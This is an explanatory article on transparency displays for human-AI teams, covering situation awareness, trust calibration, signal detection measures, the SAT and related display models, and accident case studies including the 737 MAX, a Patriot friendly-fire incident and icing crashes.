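# Transparency displays for human-AI teams: showing an AI system's reasoning, confidence and limits without overloading the operator

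## What is a transparency display, and what is it meant to achieve?

A transparency display shows people working with an AI or automated system, in real time, what the system is doing and why, its confidence in its results, and whether it can handle the situation. It may be a panel on a flight deck, a layer on a ship's electronic chart or a column beside a software agent's output. In each case, people need enough information to catch a mistake in time, but reading it takes attention, and they often have the least attention to spare when a mistake would do the most harm.

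Most of the vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) collects much of it. A committee wrote the report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, drawing on about forty years of automation research to examine what also applies to AI. The report's examples and priorities are military, but the committee expected many of its research questions to apply elsewhere.

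### Display transparency and explainability

The committee divides system transparency into two parts. Display transparency gives the user a real-time understanding of the system's actions. Explainability provides, afterward, the logic, factors or reasoning on which the system based an action or recommendation.

Suppose a ship's watch officer uses a system that tracks nearby vessels and recommends course changes to avoid collisions. A chart provides display transparency if it shows, as each recommendation appears, which vessels the system has taken into account and where it expects them to be in ten minutes. A log that helps the shipping company work out the next morning why the system recommended a turn to port provides explainability.

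The difference is more in timing than in content, since the reasons for a recommendation can appear in both the live display and the log. The committee thinks that people who must act fast will decide from the live display, and that explanations will mostly help them later, by improving their mental model (their working picture of how the system behaves). When there is time to read, as when the officer plans a voyage the day before, the display and the explanations can both inform the decision.

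Full explanations have a poor record when people have to read them under pressure. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, explained its conclusions by listing the chain of rules it had applied. That helped people understand and trust the program, but the committee repeats a later criticism that such explanations are "soliloquies", which give listeners more than they want and sometimes rest on a form of reasoning they do not share.

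Writers on AI also use "transparency" to mean openness about an organisation, its data or its algorithms. This openness may matter a great deal to a regulator, but it is of little use to an officer who has ninety seconds to decide whether to turn.

### The person at the display

The *operator* is the person who supervises an AI or automated system, or who makes decisions with its help. A *decision aid* is a system that recommends an action, which the operator accepts or rejects. The collision-avoidance system on the bridge is a decision aid as long as the officer makes the turn. If the system steered the ship itself, the officer would supervise it and need to know what it was about to do early enough to stop it.

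What the operator needs in either role is *situation awareness*. The National Academies committee uses the definition that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave in 1988, which has three levels:

- Level 1 is perception. The officer sees a ferry on the radar.
- Level 2 is comprehension. The officer understands that the ferry is on a crossing course and that the ship has to give way.
- Level 3 is projection. The officer foresees that the two vessels will pass dangerously close in eight minutes unless one of them turns.

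The situation the officer must understand includes the system itself. The officer has to see that the system is tracking the ferry, understand that it has not detected the fishing boat behind the ferry, and foresee that its next recommendation may steer the ship toward that boat. Researchers have sorted the contents of a display into similar levels, from the system's current actions to its reasons and then to expected outcomes.

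Automation tends to reduce this awareness. People who monitor a system instead of doing the task themselves are slower to notice and understand problems, which researchers call being out of the loop. They are also bad at telling when this has happened to them. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little relation between people's ratings of their own situation awareness and objective measures of it. An officer who has lost situation awareness may therefore feel no need to look anything up, which is a reason not to keep all of a display's information behind a button.

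Showing everything all the time can overload the operator. *Workload* is the mental effort that tasks demand of the operator, and *overload* is the state in which those demands exceed the attention or time available, so that performance falls. In open water the officer has time to read a detailed panel, but in a strait with six vessels close by and a pilot calling on the radio, reading it may take seconds the officer would have spent looking out of the window. Automation makes such peaks worse because sudden bursts of work alternate with long quiet stretches in which people drift to other tasks. The National Academies committee adopts the goal that display transparency should let the operator keep proper awareness of the system "without becoming overloaded".

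### Brittleness and trust

A system's *performance envelope* is the range of conditions in which it performs acceptably. For the collision-avoidance system, this might include open water, moderate traffic and vessels that broadcast their positions. *Brittleness* is a system's tendency to fail abruptly outside that range. For example, if forty sailing boats without transponders cross the channel during a regatta, the system keeps recommending courses, and its display looks the same as it did the day before. In their glossary, the National Academies link brittleness to the limits of the designed performance envelope and note that the resulting failures are often unexpected.

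The National Academies committee's explanation of why AI is brittle is now dated. The committee wrote that AI performs well only in situations that its programming or training data cover, and expected it to remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future. Systems in 2026 can handle far more than the systems the committee was considering. However, the definition does not depend on how many situations a system can handle, and operators may find a more capable system's limits harder to remember because they encounter them less often.

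An operator who knows roughly where the system becomes unreliable can adjust to it. *Trust calibration* is the match between how far people trust a system and how reliable it is. The officer who follows the system's advice in open water but checks every recommendation against the radar in a crowded harbour has well-calibrated trust, if the system really is less reliable in harbours. Poor calibration produces two kinds of error, which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) defines for decision aids. *Misuse* is accepting wrong advice, as when the officer follows a recommendation to turn towards the fishing boat. *Disuse* is rejecting right advice, as when the officer dismisses a sound warning about the ferry, perhaps because the last two warnings were false.

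Calibration alone does not guarantee good decisions. The National Academies committee cites conflicting experimental results and one explanation for them, that calibration stops mattering when person and machine perform well and badly in the same cases. If neither the officer nor the system's cameras can see well in fog, an officer who knows the system is unreliable in fog still has nothing better to rely on. A display helps most when the operator has an independent way to check the system, such as a second sensor, local knowledge or time to slow down.

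### What the committee recommended and what it left open

The National Academies committee repeats the prevailing advice that a transparency display should be integrated, simple and graphical. An integrated display combines several related values in one graphic, so that the operator sees directly how they relate. For example, the chart could shade the stretch of water where the two ships would come too close, instead of printing the ferry's distance, bearing and speed in three boxes. This advice is a reasonable starting point for a designer, but the committee cites no experiment to support it and calls for research on how best to present such information in realistic tasks.

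The committee still wanted methods that would improve performance, situation awareness and trust calibration without overloading the operator. The studies it had reviewed gave conflicting evidence about how large the risk of overload was. In one from 2019, workload rose when a display added information about uncertainty, but in several published between 2014 and 2017, more transparency left perceived workload unchanged. The content of the displays also varied so much between studies that the committee could not say which items were the most valuable to show in real time.

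Researchers also disagreed about when operators should get this information. Some argued that live displays are more necessary when a system learns, because the operator's mental model soon goes out of date. Others replied that people in fast and demanding military work have no attention left for evaluating an AI system, so they must learn what they need in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. The committee did not choose between these views, and asked for research on when to present each kind of information and whether a display should show it continuously, in sequence or on demand.

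The hardest item on the list was how to show that a system is brittle, which the committee describes as being at or near the limits of its performance envelope. It singled out systems that lack the "self-awareness" to recognise those limits. The National Academies use that term only to mean a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities, so that it can alert people to step in or attach accurate confidence levels to its outputs.

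If the system can detect when it is unreliable, the remaining problem is how to present the warning, but otherwise the display has no warning to present. On the morning of the regatta, the collision-avoidance system does not register most of the sailing boats, so it has no reason to lower its estimate of its own reliability. A gauge showing that estimate will read "high", and an officer who trusts it is worse off than one who has no gauge. A display can still show which objects the system has taken into account, so that the officer can compare them with the view from the window. That takes time, and it works only if the officer thinks of looking.

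### Measuring how well people use advice

To find out whether a display achieves its purpose, researchers need to measure how well operators use what it shows. The share of correct decisions is a poor measure on its own. If a decision aid is right 75% of the time, an operator who accepts every recommendation will also be right 75% of the time, even without looking at the display.

Researchers therefore measure two rates separately. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of correct advice the operator accepts. The *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong advice the operator rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice the operator accepts, which equals 1 minus the correct rejection rate. Disuse lowers H, and misuse raises F.

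Both rates depend on the operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong and on their general readiness to accept advice. An officer who only becomes more compliant will accept more right advice and more wrong advice without judging it any better. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, measures the two separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from medicine. In 1949 a speaker told American radiologists that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that some were more willing than others to call an image positive, which explained the disagreement.

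In its application to a decision aid, the theory supposes that each recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of how sound it is. Right advice looks sounder on average, but impressions vary, so that right and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves along one scale. The operator accepts whenever the impression passes a certain threshold, the criterion. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. *Response bias*, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between them. Both come out in standard deviations:

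d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong, and larger values mean the operator can do so better. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means the operator leans towards rejecting it.

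In this invented example, an aid gives 400 recommendations, 300 right and 100 wrong, and the operator works through them once with display A and once with display B.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 255 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Hit rate | 85% | 95% |
| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.29 | 1.90 |
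| Response bias (c) | −0.39 | −0.70 |
| Correct decisions | 315 of 400 (79%) | 345 of 400 (86%) |

For display A, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ = 1.036 + 0.253 = 1.29 and c = −(1.036 − 0.253)/2 = −0.39. For display B, z(0.95) is 1.645, and the same steps give d′ = 1.90 and c = −0.70.

Display B is clearly better on accuracy and sensitivity, but the operator catches no more of the aid's errors than before and still accepts 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations. The whole gain comes from 30 correct recommendations that the operator used to reject and now accepts. Disuse has fallen from 15% to 5%, while misuse has stayed at 40%. Whether this improves safety depends on the work. If rejecting good advice delays the ship by a few minutes and accepting bad advice can cause a collision, the main benefit of display B is saved time.

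The value of c also changes, because it is measured from the midpoint between the curves for right and wrong advice. The curve for right advice is now further from the curve for wrong advice, so the midpoint has moved too. The criterion has not moved relative to the wrong-advice curve, so it is now further on the accepting side of the midpoint. This change in c could be misread as greater compliance, but the operator accepts wrong advice exactly as often as before.

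Tatasciore and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Among participants who saw no confidence ratings, a more transparent display raised the hit rate from 85% to 91%, but the correct rejection rate only from 72% to 73%.

Another reason to read d′ alongside the two rates is that d′ is independent of response bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal width as especially doubtful. An experiment can test this assumption only if participants grade each recommendation, for instance from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right", instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

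## What has gone wrong when operators could not see a system's limits?

Accident inquiries describe cases in which automation encountered conditions it could not handle and its operators found out too late. Unlike most AI, these systems followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but their operators, like those of AI systems, had to judge the system from what they could see of it.

Inquiries are good at establishing what the automation did and which warnings reached the crew, but they are much weaker evidence that a better display would have saved anyone. Faulty parts, gaps in training, and decisions by manufacturers and regulators also contributed to these accidents, and nobody can repeat the events with a different display. Because inquiries follow disasters, they leave out the many occasions when the same automation worked.

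### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) lists the death tolls as 189 and 157.

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too far and risk a stall, a sudden loss of lift. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software Boeing added to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When a sensor reported too high an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing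 meets the air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. It acted only while the pilots flew by hand, and it did not notify them.

In both accidents a faulty sensor reported a steep angle that did not exist, and MCAS pushed the nose towards the ground. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control columns, but MCAS started again after five seconds if the reading stayed high, as *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* explains. A pilot who used the switches would have seen the problem go away and then come back.

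On the Lion Air flight, the control column began to shake, warning of a stall, as soon as the nose wheel left the runway. Messages warned of disagreements between the airspeed readings and between the altitude readings. The large trim wheels between the pilots turned whenever the stabiliser moved, but they turn the same way for the autopilot, an older automatic trim system and the pilots' own switches, so they did not identify the cause. Nothing on the display named MCAS, and Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual and the conversion training. The House Transportation Committee's inquiry into the accidents traced how an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors had come not to work on the MAX.

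The Lion Air crew correctly reported a flight control problem to air traffic control, but they did not know that a faulty sensor was the common cause of their many alerts.

It is hard to say how much a better display would have changed. The evening before, another crew had landed the same aircraft safely despite the same faulty sensor, shaking control column and repeated MCAS movements. Some writers have argued that the crews who crashed could have recovered too. Skraaning and colleagues also wonder whether silent software would have been safe enough if it had compared several sensors, maintenance had been more reliable, and the rest of the cockpit had not overloaded the pilots.

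Skraaning and colleagues distinguish two almost opposite meanings of automation transparency. In the *seeing-into* sense, which matches display transparency, the operator can observe what the automation is doing and why. In the *seeing-through* sense, common in remote control and computer networking, the technology works so smoothly that the user stops noticing it. Boeing deliberately kept quiet about MCAS. Early design documents show that it considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, then merged it with the failure light for the older trim system. Boeing also warned in its meeting minutes that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

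Even the original light might not have helped, because it would have signalled a failure of MCAS, not its activation. In both accidents, MCAS worked as designed but acted on a false reading. The light would have come on only if the system had checked whether the reading was plausible.

Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe returned to the case in a 2022 journal article, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, and called it a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency". The underlying design has an older name, "strong and silent" automation, which the engineer Dave Kaber credits to Sarter and Woods (1994) in *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*. Kaber uses it for automation that gives no feedback, so operators lose track of which mode it is in. MCAS was strong because it could move the stabiliser without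 the pilots' consent, and silent because nothing in the cockpit identified it.

### A friendly aircraft on a Patriot screen

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, was heading straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and, with about one minute to decide, fired.

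The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight path and other characteristics. The criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. One criterion was the lack of a reply to the electronic query. The operators' own check was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the aircraft.

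The ministry's summary mentions nothing on the screen except the symbol, so it is unclear whether the operators could have called up the criteria or any measure of doubt. According to the summary, their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had included little on recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

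The inquiry also concluded that the Tornado's reply equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying without the equipment, but a crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended modifying the Tornado so that every kind of failure would trigger the warning.

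No official account treats the screen as the sole cause. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and judged that the battery had followed existing procedures. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. The Tornado shootdown was one of two friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot units that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted in that campaign, and the laboratory put the rate at 18% of engagements.

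### The autopilot over Roselawn

On 31 October 1994 American Eagle flight 4184, a twin-propeller ATR 72 on its way to Chicago, circled for 39 minutes near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting for its turn to land. Ice built up on the wings, the aircraft rolled over, and all 68 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) gives the sequence almost second by second:

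- At 15:33 the crew, flying on autopilot, extended the flaps (panels that add lift at low speed) because the nose was uncomfortably high.
- At 15:41 a caution chime sounded. The crew switched on the de-icing boots, rubber strips on the front edges of the wings that inflate to crack off ice.
- At 15:48 one pilot mentioned seeing some ice, and at 15:55 the first officer remarked that it was still there. Neither sounded worried.
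- At 15:57:21, during a descent to 8,000 feet, an alarm warned that the aircraft was flying too fast for extended flaps, and the crew retracted them. The autopilot raised the nose to keep the rate of descent constant.
- At 15:57:33 the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft, began to move without any command. About half a second later they swung almost to their limit and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute after that.

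The cause was a ridge of ice behind the de-icing boots, where they could not remove it. As the nose rose, the ridge disturbed the air over the right aileron until the airflow forced the aileron out of position. The aircraft was outside its performance envelope. Regulators had certified it for icing in clouds with an average droplet size of up to 50 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), but the NTSB estimated that some drops near Roselawn were as large as 2,000 microns.

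The crew had an amber light that came on when a probe under the wing detected ice, and a second probe outside the captain's window that they could see directly. Both could show that ice was forming, but not that it was a kind the aircraft could not handle. Crews had no reliable way to tell the droplet sizes apart in flight, so this was not information that a designer had left off the panel. The stall warning did not help either, because even on its more cautious icing setting it would not sound below an angle of attack of 11.2 degrees, and the ailerons went out of control at about 5 degrees.

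The pilots concluded from what they could see that they were in ordinary icing. Their training had prepared them for a gradual loss of speed and then a shaking control column, and neither occurred. The NTSB judged that they would probably have left the area if they could have seen the ridge or had another way to tell that the conditions were unsafe. This is as close as an official inquiry comes to finding that better information would have prevented the accident, but it is still a counterfactual judgement.

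French investigators at the BEA drew nearly the opposite conclusion, holding that the airline had already given its crews ample instructions about icing and that the pilots' failure to follow them and leave the icing conditions led directly to the accident. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported the BEA's position that the manufacturer, ATR, had specifically advised operators that icing could lead to an autopilot disconnection and a roll. The NTSB considered this advice too vague to tell pilots when they were in danger. *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reproduces the NTSB's later, revised statement of probable cause, which still says that the aircraft was susceptible to this loss of control and that the crew were unable to recover.

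### Silent compensation and abrupt handover

A week after the Roselawn accident, before investigators had settled on a cause, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) warned that an autopilot can mask the effect of ice on the ailerons. As ice changes the forces on them, the autopilot adjusts its commands to compensate. When the force or the position error passes a threshold, the autopilot disconnects, and the ailerons react to the full abnormal force.

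Suppose, for illustration, that an autopilot can apply up to 10 units of force, and that ice makes it apply 2, then 5, then 9 to hold the wings at the same angle. The attitude display looks the same throughout because the autopilot keeps that angle constant. When holding the angle takes 11 units, the autopilot disconnects, and the pilot, who was applying no force, suddenly has to apply all 11. A display showing how much of its available force the autopilot was using would have changed well before the angle did.

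Roselawn is an imperfect example of this. The ailerons moved for only about half a second before the autopilot disconnected, so there is little sign that it had been holding back a roll for long. The autopilot contributed more clearly by raising the nose into the range where the ailerons became unstable. In its letter, the NTSB also doubted whether a pilot flying by hand could have recovered once the ailerons had swung fully over.

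Comair flight 3272 crashed near Monroe, Michigan, on 9 January 1997. According to the FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, ice and low airspeed led to a loss of control when the autopilot disconnected automatically, and all 29 people on board died. The Los Angeles Times article *Air Crash Investigation Calls for Change in Anti-Icing Procedures* reported that in the last turn, the autopilot banked the aircraft about 20 degrees to the left, then turned the control wheel to the right to stop the bank from growing.

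Pilots flying by hand would have had to hold the control wheel to one side themselves. The NTSB's *Comair Findings* conclude that they would likely have noticed the increasing force, realised that the aircraft was no longer performing normally, and sped up or otherwise changed the situation in time. The wheel had been working as a display, and engaging the autopilot removed that information without replacing it.

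After Roselawn, the FAA prohibited the autopilot on aircraft with similar controls whenever pilots saw signs of severe icing, such as ice on the wing behind the protected area. It had earlier imposed a stricter rule on the ATR 42, a smaller version of the ATR 72, banning the autopilot in icing after one of the planes rolled out of control in ice in 1988 and recovered. The FAA later lifted that ban for aircraft with small fins on the wing that help keep the airflow attached. The ATR 72 had the fins from the start, so no ban applied to flight 4184.

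MCAS and the Patriot computer each fit only part of the pattern. MCAS kept acting against the pilots and never handed over control. The Patriot computer gave its operators about a minute to make a decision, rather than hiding a growing problem. In both cases, as in the icing accidents, the operators saw a result, such as a dropping nose, a hostile symbol or a steady turn, but not enough of the cause to recognise that the automation was working from a bad reading or nearing its limits.

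Skraaning and colleagues call the MAX a cautionary case but do not think it refutes silent automation. Their counterexample is electronic stability control, which corrects a car's loss of grip without telling the driver what it is doing and saves thousands of lives a year. They leave open which features of a task should determine whether automation discloses what it is doing. One plausible test is whether the operator may ever have to take over or correct the automation. Boeing assumed that pilots would never need to intervene with MCAS, but a single faulty sensor made intervention necessary.

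## What should the display tell the operator?

If an operator may have to correct an automated system, the designer has to choose which facts about the system to display. Several researchers have listed such facts, and they agree on much of the content but not on how to sort it or when the operator should see it.

### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the SAT model at the US Army Research Laboratory. An agent, in their usage, is a system that pursues goals with some independence. The model borrows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and turns them into three kinds of information about the agent:

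- Level 1 is what the system is doing and trying to do: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen: the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in these predictions.

On the ship's bridge, level 1 might show a proposed turn of 20 degrees to starboard. Level 2 would add that the ferry has right of way and that shallow water rules out a turn to port. Level 3 would add that the ship is expected to pass half a mile behind the ferry in nine minutes if the ferry keeps its course.

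Endsley's levels build on one another, since the officer cannot foresee a close pass without first understanding that the courses cross. The SAT model's levels do not depend on each other in this way, and Chen and colleagues thought that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, not the reasoning.

They also did not expect trust to rise with each added level, because an operator should trust a system less if the display reveals that the system is unreliable. They expected extra information to add to workload, although a display that calculates the outcome saves the operator from working it out.

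The boundaries between the levels are loose. Chen and colleagues list a system's past performance under both level 2 and level 3, for example.

### The Army's squad member display

The laboratory applied the model to the Autonomous Squad Member, a small robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. The robot decides for itself whether to move on, go around an obstacle or seek cover, and a soldier follows its activity on a small display.

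The 2014 plan for level 2 put three kinds of icon on a satellite map of possible routes. The first marked hazards to the robot, such as rough ground where it could overheat. The second marked helpful conditions, such as a clear line of sight. The third marked information the robot lacked. For example, a blue icon with a phone mast meant the robot had no data on signal strength in that area. The soldier could then supply the information or choose another route.

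In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested a simpler version in simulation. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a later version, which was also simulated.

| | 2015 display | Later display |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Four icons for perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, coloured green, yellow or red | The robot's location, goal and resources, the objects it has detected, and its reading of what the squad is doing |
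| Level 2 | Map zones for shelling, communications and terrain, red for a hazard and green for an advantage | The main motive behind the current action, such as saving time or saving resources |
| Level 3 | A second set of icons for the robot's expected condition at the end of the route | Predicted outcomes, including resource use and arrival time |
| Uncertainty | Opacity of the map zones | Halos around the map icons |

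Boyce and colleagues gave 45 students one of three displays: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three levels with uncertainty. The students watched the robot travel six routes and answered questions about it. On the questions that every group could answer from its display, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. Trust rose during the session only in the group shown levels 1 and 2.

The gap was much larger when the researchers asked why the robot's resources had fallen. Students with level 1 alone averaged 31%, against 86% with two levels and 79% with all three. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the three-way comparison as unfair because the first group's display had no hazard zones. The scores still show what the level 1 icons lacked, since a battery icon that turns yellow shows a soldier that something has happened but not whether the next hill will make it worse.

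In the later experiment, each participant used four versions of the display while also watching a virtual landscape for threats. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better with all three levels than with only the first two. Marking the uncertainty brought no further gain. Participants reported about the same workload with every version.

These results are hard to combine because "level 2" meant different things in the two displays. In the 2015 display, it was a map of hazards. In the later one, information about the surroundings counted as level 1, and level 2 was a single icon for the robot's motive. A designer who reads that "adding level 2" helped or failed to help needs to check what the display showed. The same caution applies to studies of whether extra levels improve decisions, which is a separate question from whether people understand the robot.

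### Information in both directions

The later display included the robot's interpretation of what the squad was doing. If it showed the squad taking cover when the soldiers were only resting, they could see that the robot was about to act on a mistake, but they could not correct the mistake through the display.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* therefore extends the model to two-way transparency. The person and the system share their goals, reasoning and predictions, and keep each other informed about their parts of the work. In the article's example, a plan satisfies three constraints. The operator may know from intelligence reports, which the system cannot see, that the third constraint no longer matters, and can tell the system to ignore it. The system then recalculates its plan and shows the new predicted outcome.

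On a two-way display, the operator can use Level 2 information to correct the system's reasoning, so the display has to show the reasons in a form the operator can edit. If the system is steering around a buoy that the officer knows a crew removed this morning, the officer can delete the buoy and get a better course. On a one-way display, the officer could read the reason but only accept or reject the turn.

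The authors suggested a chat box for such corrections, but thought that either the operator would need extensive training or the system would need to read natural language reliably. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle. There is still little evidence on how well systems use what people tell them. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues repeat Chen's observation that far fewer studies have examined this direction, from person to system.

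Holder and colleagues also describe a practical way to plan the exchange, which Holder and a co-author used for an AI assistant for cybersecurity analysts. They first listed the data the assistant would need, the assessments it would make and the recommendations it would produce, with the uncertainty in each. They then worked out how an analyst would need to examine those details. This order helps designers spot reasons they would like to display but the software never produces.

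### Lyons's list and the National Academies table

The SAT model sorts information by how it contributes to the operator's understanding. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, sorted it by subject, under six headings that he called models:

- The *intentional model* covers why the robot exists and how it should behave towards people, including when it may override an instruction.
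- The *task model* covers its current step, goal, progress, capabilities and errors. A rescue drone that hovers for a long time is behaving normally if it is checking a victim for signs of life, but something is probably wrong if it should be flying home.
- The *analytical model* covers how it reaches decisions. Suppose it chooses search areas by combining satellite images with ground sensors. An operator who knows that the ground sensors are compromised can then take over the navigation.
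- The *environment model* covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits. If hostile fire forces the drone to climb, the operator should learn that its sensors work less well at that height.
- The *teamwork model* covers which tasks belong to the robot, which belong to the person, and how much autonomy the robot currently has.
- The *human state model* covers the system's estimate of the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue.

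The original SAT model leaves out the last two because it concerns only the agent. A pilot who understands everything the autopilot is doing can still wrongly assume it is also monitoring the airspeed. The 2018 extension of the model added the division of labour.

The National Academies committee compiled its table from the existing literature and sorted the entries by level of situation awareness and by type of information. Like the other two lists, the table includes goals, plans, progress, reasons and predicted outcomes. It gives more prominence than they do to the system's limits: how the system might err, whether it can handle the present situation, and whether it will be able to handle the next. The table also includes the system's current mode, meaning which of several sets of rules the system is following.

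None of these lists ranks its entries or gives a layout, so they work better as checklists than as screen designs. A designer can review an accident or a near miss and ask which missing item would have changed what the operator did.

### Showing which data the system used

Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, gave a shorter list and put a different item first, the information the system has and lacks about the situation. The National Academies committee also cites Endsley and the psychologist Christopher Wickens on the value of showing the raw data a system includes in its assessment, because people can then see the system's limits and biases for themselves.

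Showing which vessels the system is tracking gives the officer information that the system's reasons don't. A reason such as "turning to avoid the ferry" can be accurate even if the system has missed the fishing boat behind the ferry. If the chart puts a ring around every vessel the system is tracking, the officer can tell that the system has missed the fishing boat because it has no ring.

Such a display can also show when two apparent pieces of evidence are the same one. In the Patriot shootdown, a list of the criteria behind the symbol could have shown the crew that the computer had already taken the missing reply into account, though nobody can know whether they would have read it in time.

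In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley lists the cues people use to judge information: where it came from, the conditions under which it was gathered, how recent it is, how noisy it is, and whether it conflicts with other data. Fluent text from a chatbot tends to hide all of them. For example, an answer that combines a ten-second-old sensor reading with this morning's weather report reads equally smoothly throughout.

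The approach has a limit with machine learning systems. A designer can easily mark the objects a system has detected, but showing which features of an image led to the detection is much harder, and even the developers may not know. Endsley notes that methods such as heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result, have often been more useful to developers than to users.

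### Four kinds of uncertainty

The SAT model places uncertainty at level 3, along with predictions. But a system can also be unsure about what is in front of it now. The researchers counted the halos on the squad member display as level 3 information, but the halos marked doubt about objects the robot had already detected.

The National Academies committee divides uncertainty more finely, into uncertainty about data, comprehension, projection and decisions, following a 2012 book by Endsley and Debra Jones. In an invented example, a ship's radar picks up a faint echo three miles ahead on a wet night.

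*Data uncertainty* concerns the incoming information. The echo disappears on some sweeps because of the rain, its last position is 40 seconds old, and no transponder signal confirms it.

*Comprehension uncertainty* concerns how the system combines and classifies the data. The software gives a 70% chance that the echo is a fishing boat and a 30% chance that it is rain. A clearer radar picture would help, but the software might still confuse the two if its developers trained it on too few examples.

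*Projection uncertainty* is uncertainty about what will happen next. Even if the officer could see that the vessel was a fishing boat, it might hold its course or stop to haul in its nets. The system estimates an 80% chance that it will hold its course.

*Decision uncertainty* concerns whether the chosen action will work. The system recommends a turn to starboard. Suppose the turn has a 95% chance of leaving enough room if the boat holds its course, a 60% chance if it stops, and is certain to be safe if the echo is rain. The overall chance of success is then

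(0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95) + (0.70 × 0.20 × 0.60) + (0.30 × 1.00) = 0.916

or about 92%.

A display that shows only "92%" leaves out most of what the officer could act on, because the useful response depends on what is in doubt. If the data are in doubt, the officer has reason to adjust the radar or wait for another sweep. If it is unclear what the echo is, a lookout with binoculars may be able to identify it. A radio call may establish what the boat intends to do. If it is still unclear whether the turn will work, the officer can slow down or turn further.

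The figure can also be high when the classification is uncertain. If the echo were equally likely to be a boat or rain, the same calculation would give 94%, because rain is harmless. The turn would look safer even though the classification was no better than a guess. A designer therefore has to state what a confidence figure refers to before anyone can test whether it helps people decide when to rely on the system.

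### Before, during or after the work?

Endsley and Miller disagree about timing, a question the National Academies committee left open. Endsley favours live displays for systems that learn. Good training can give operators a lasting mental model of fixed automation, but a learning system may change every month, week or day, and its users may not hear about the change. As Endsley put it in 2019, the operator "can't just train once and be done". A live display can show what the system can do now, including changes the operator has missed.

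Miller (2021), cited by the committee, argues that busy military operators cannot use such a display and should get the information before or after the work. Holder and colleagues, who use Miller's term "displaced transparency" for this, recommend training people on real data from their own site, because trainers often use examples that show a product at its best. They also recommend letting trainees experience the product's failures before they encounter them on the job.

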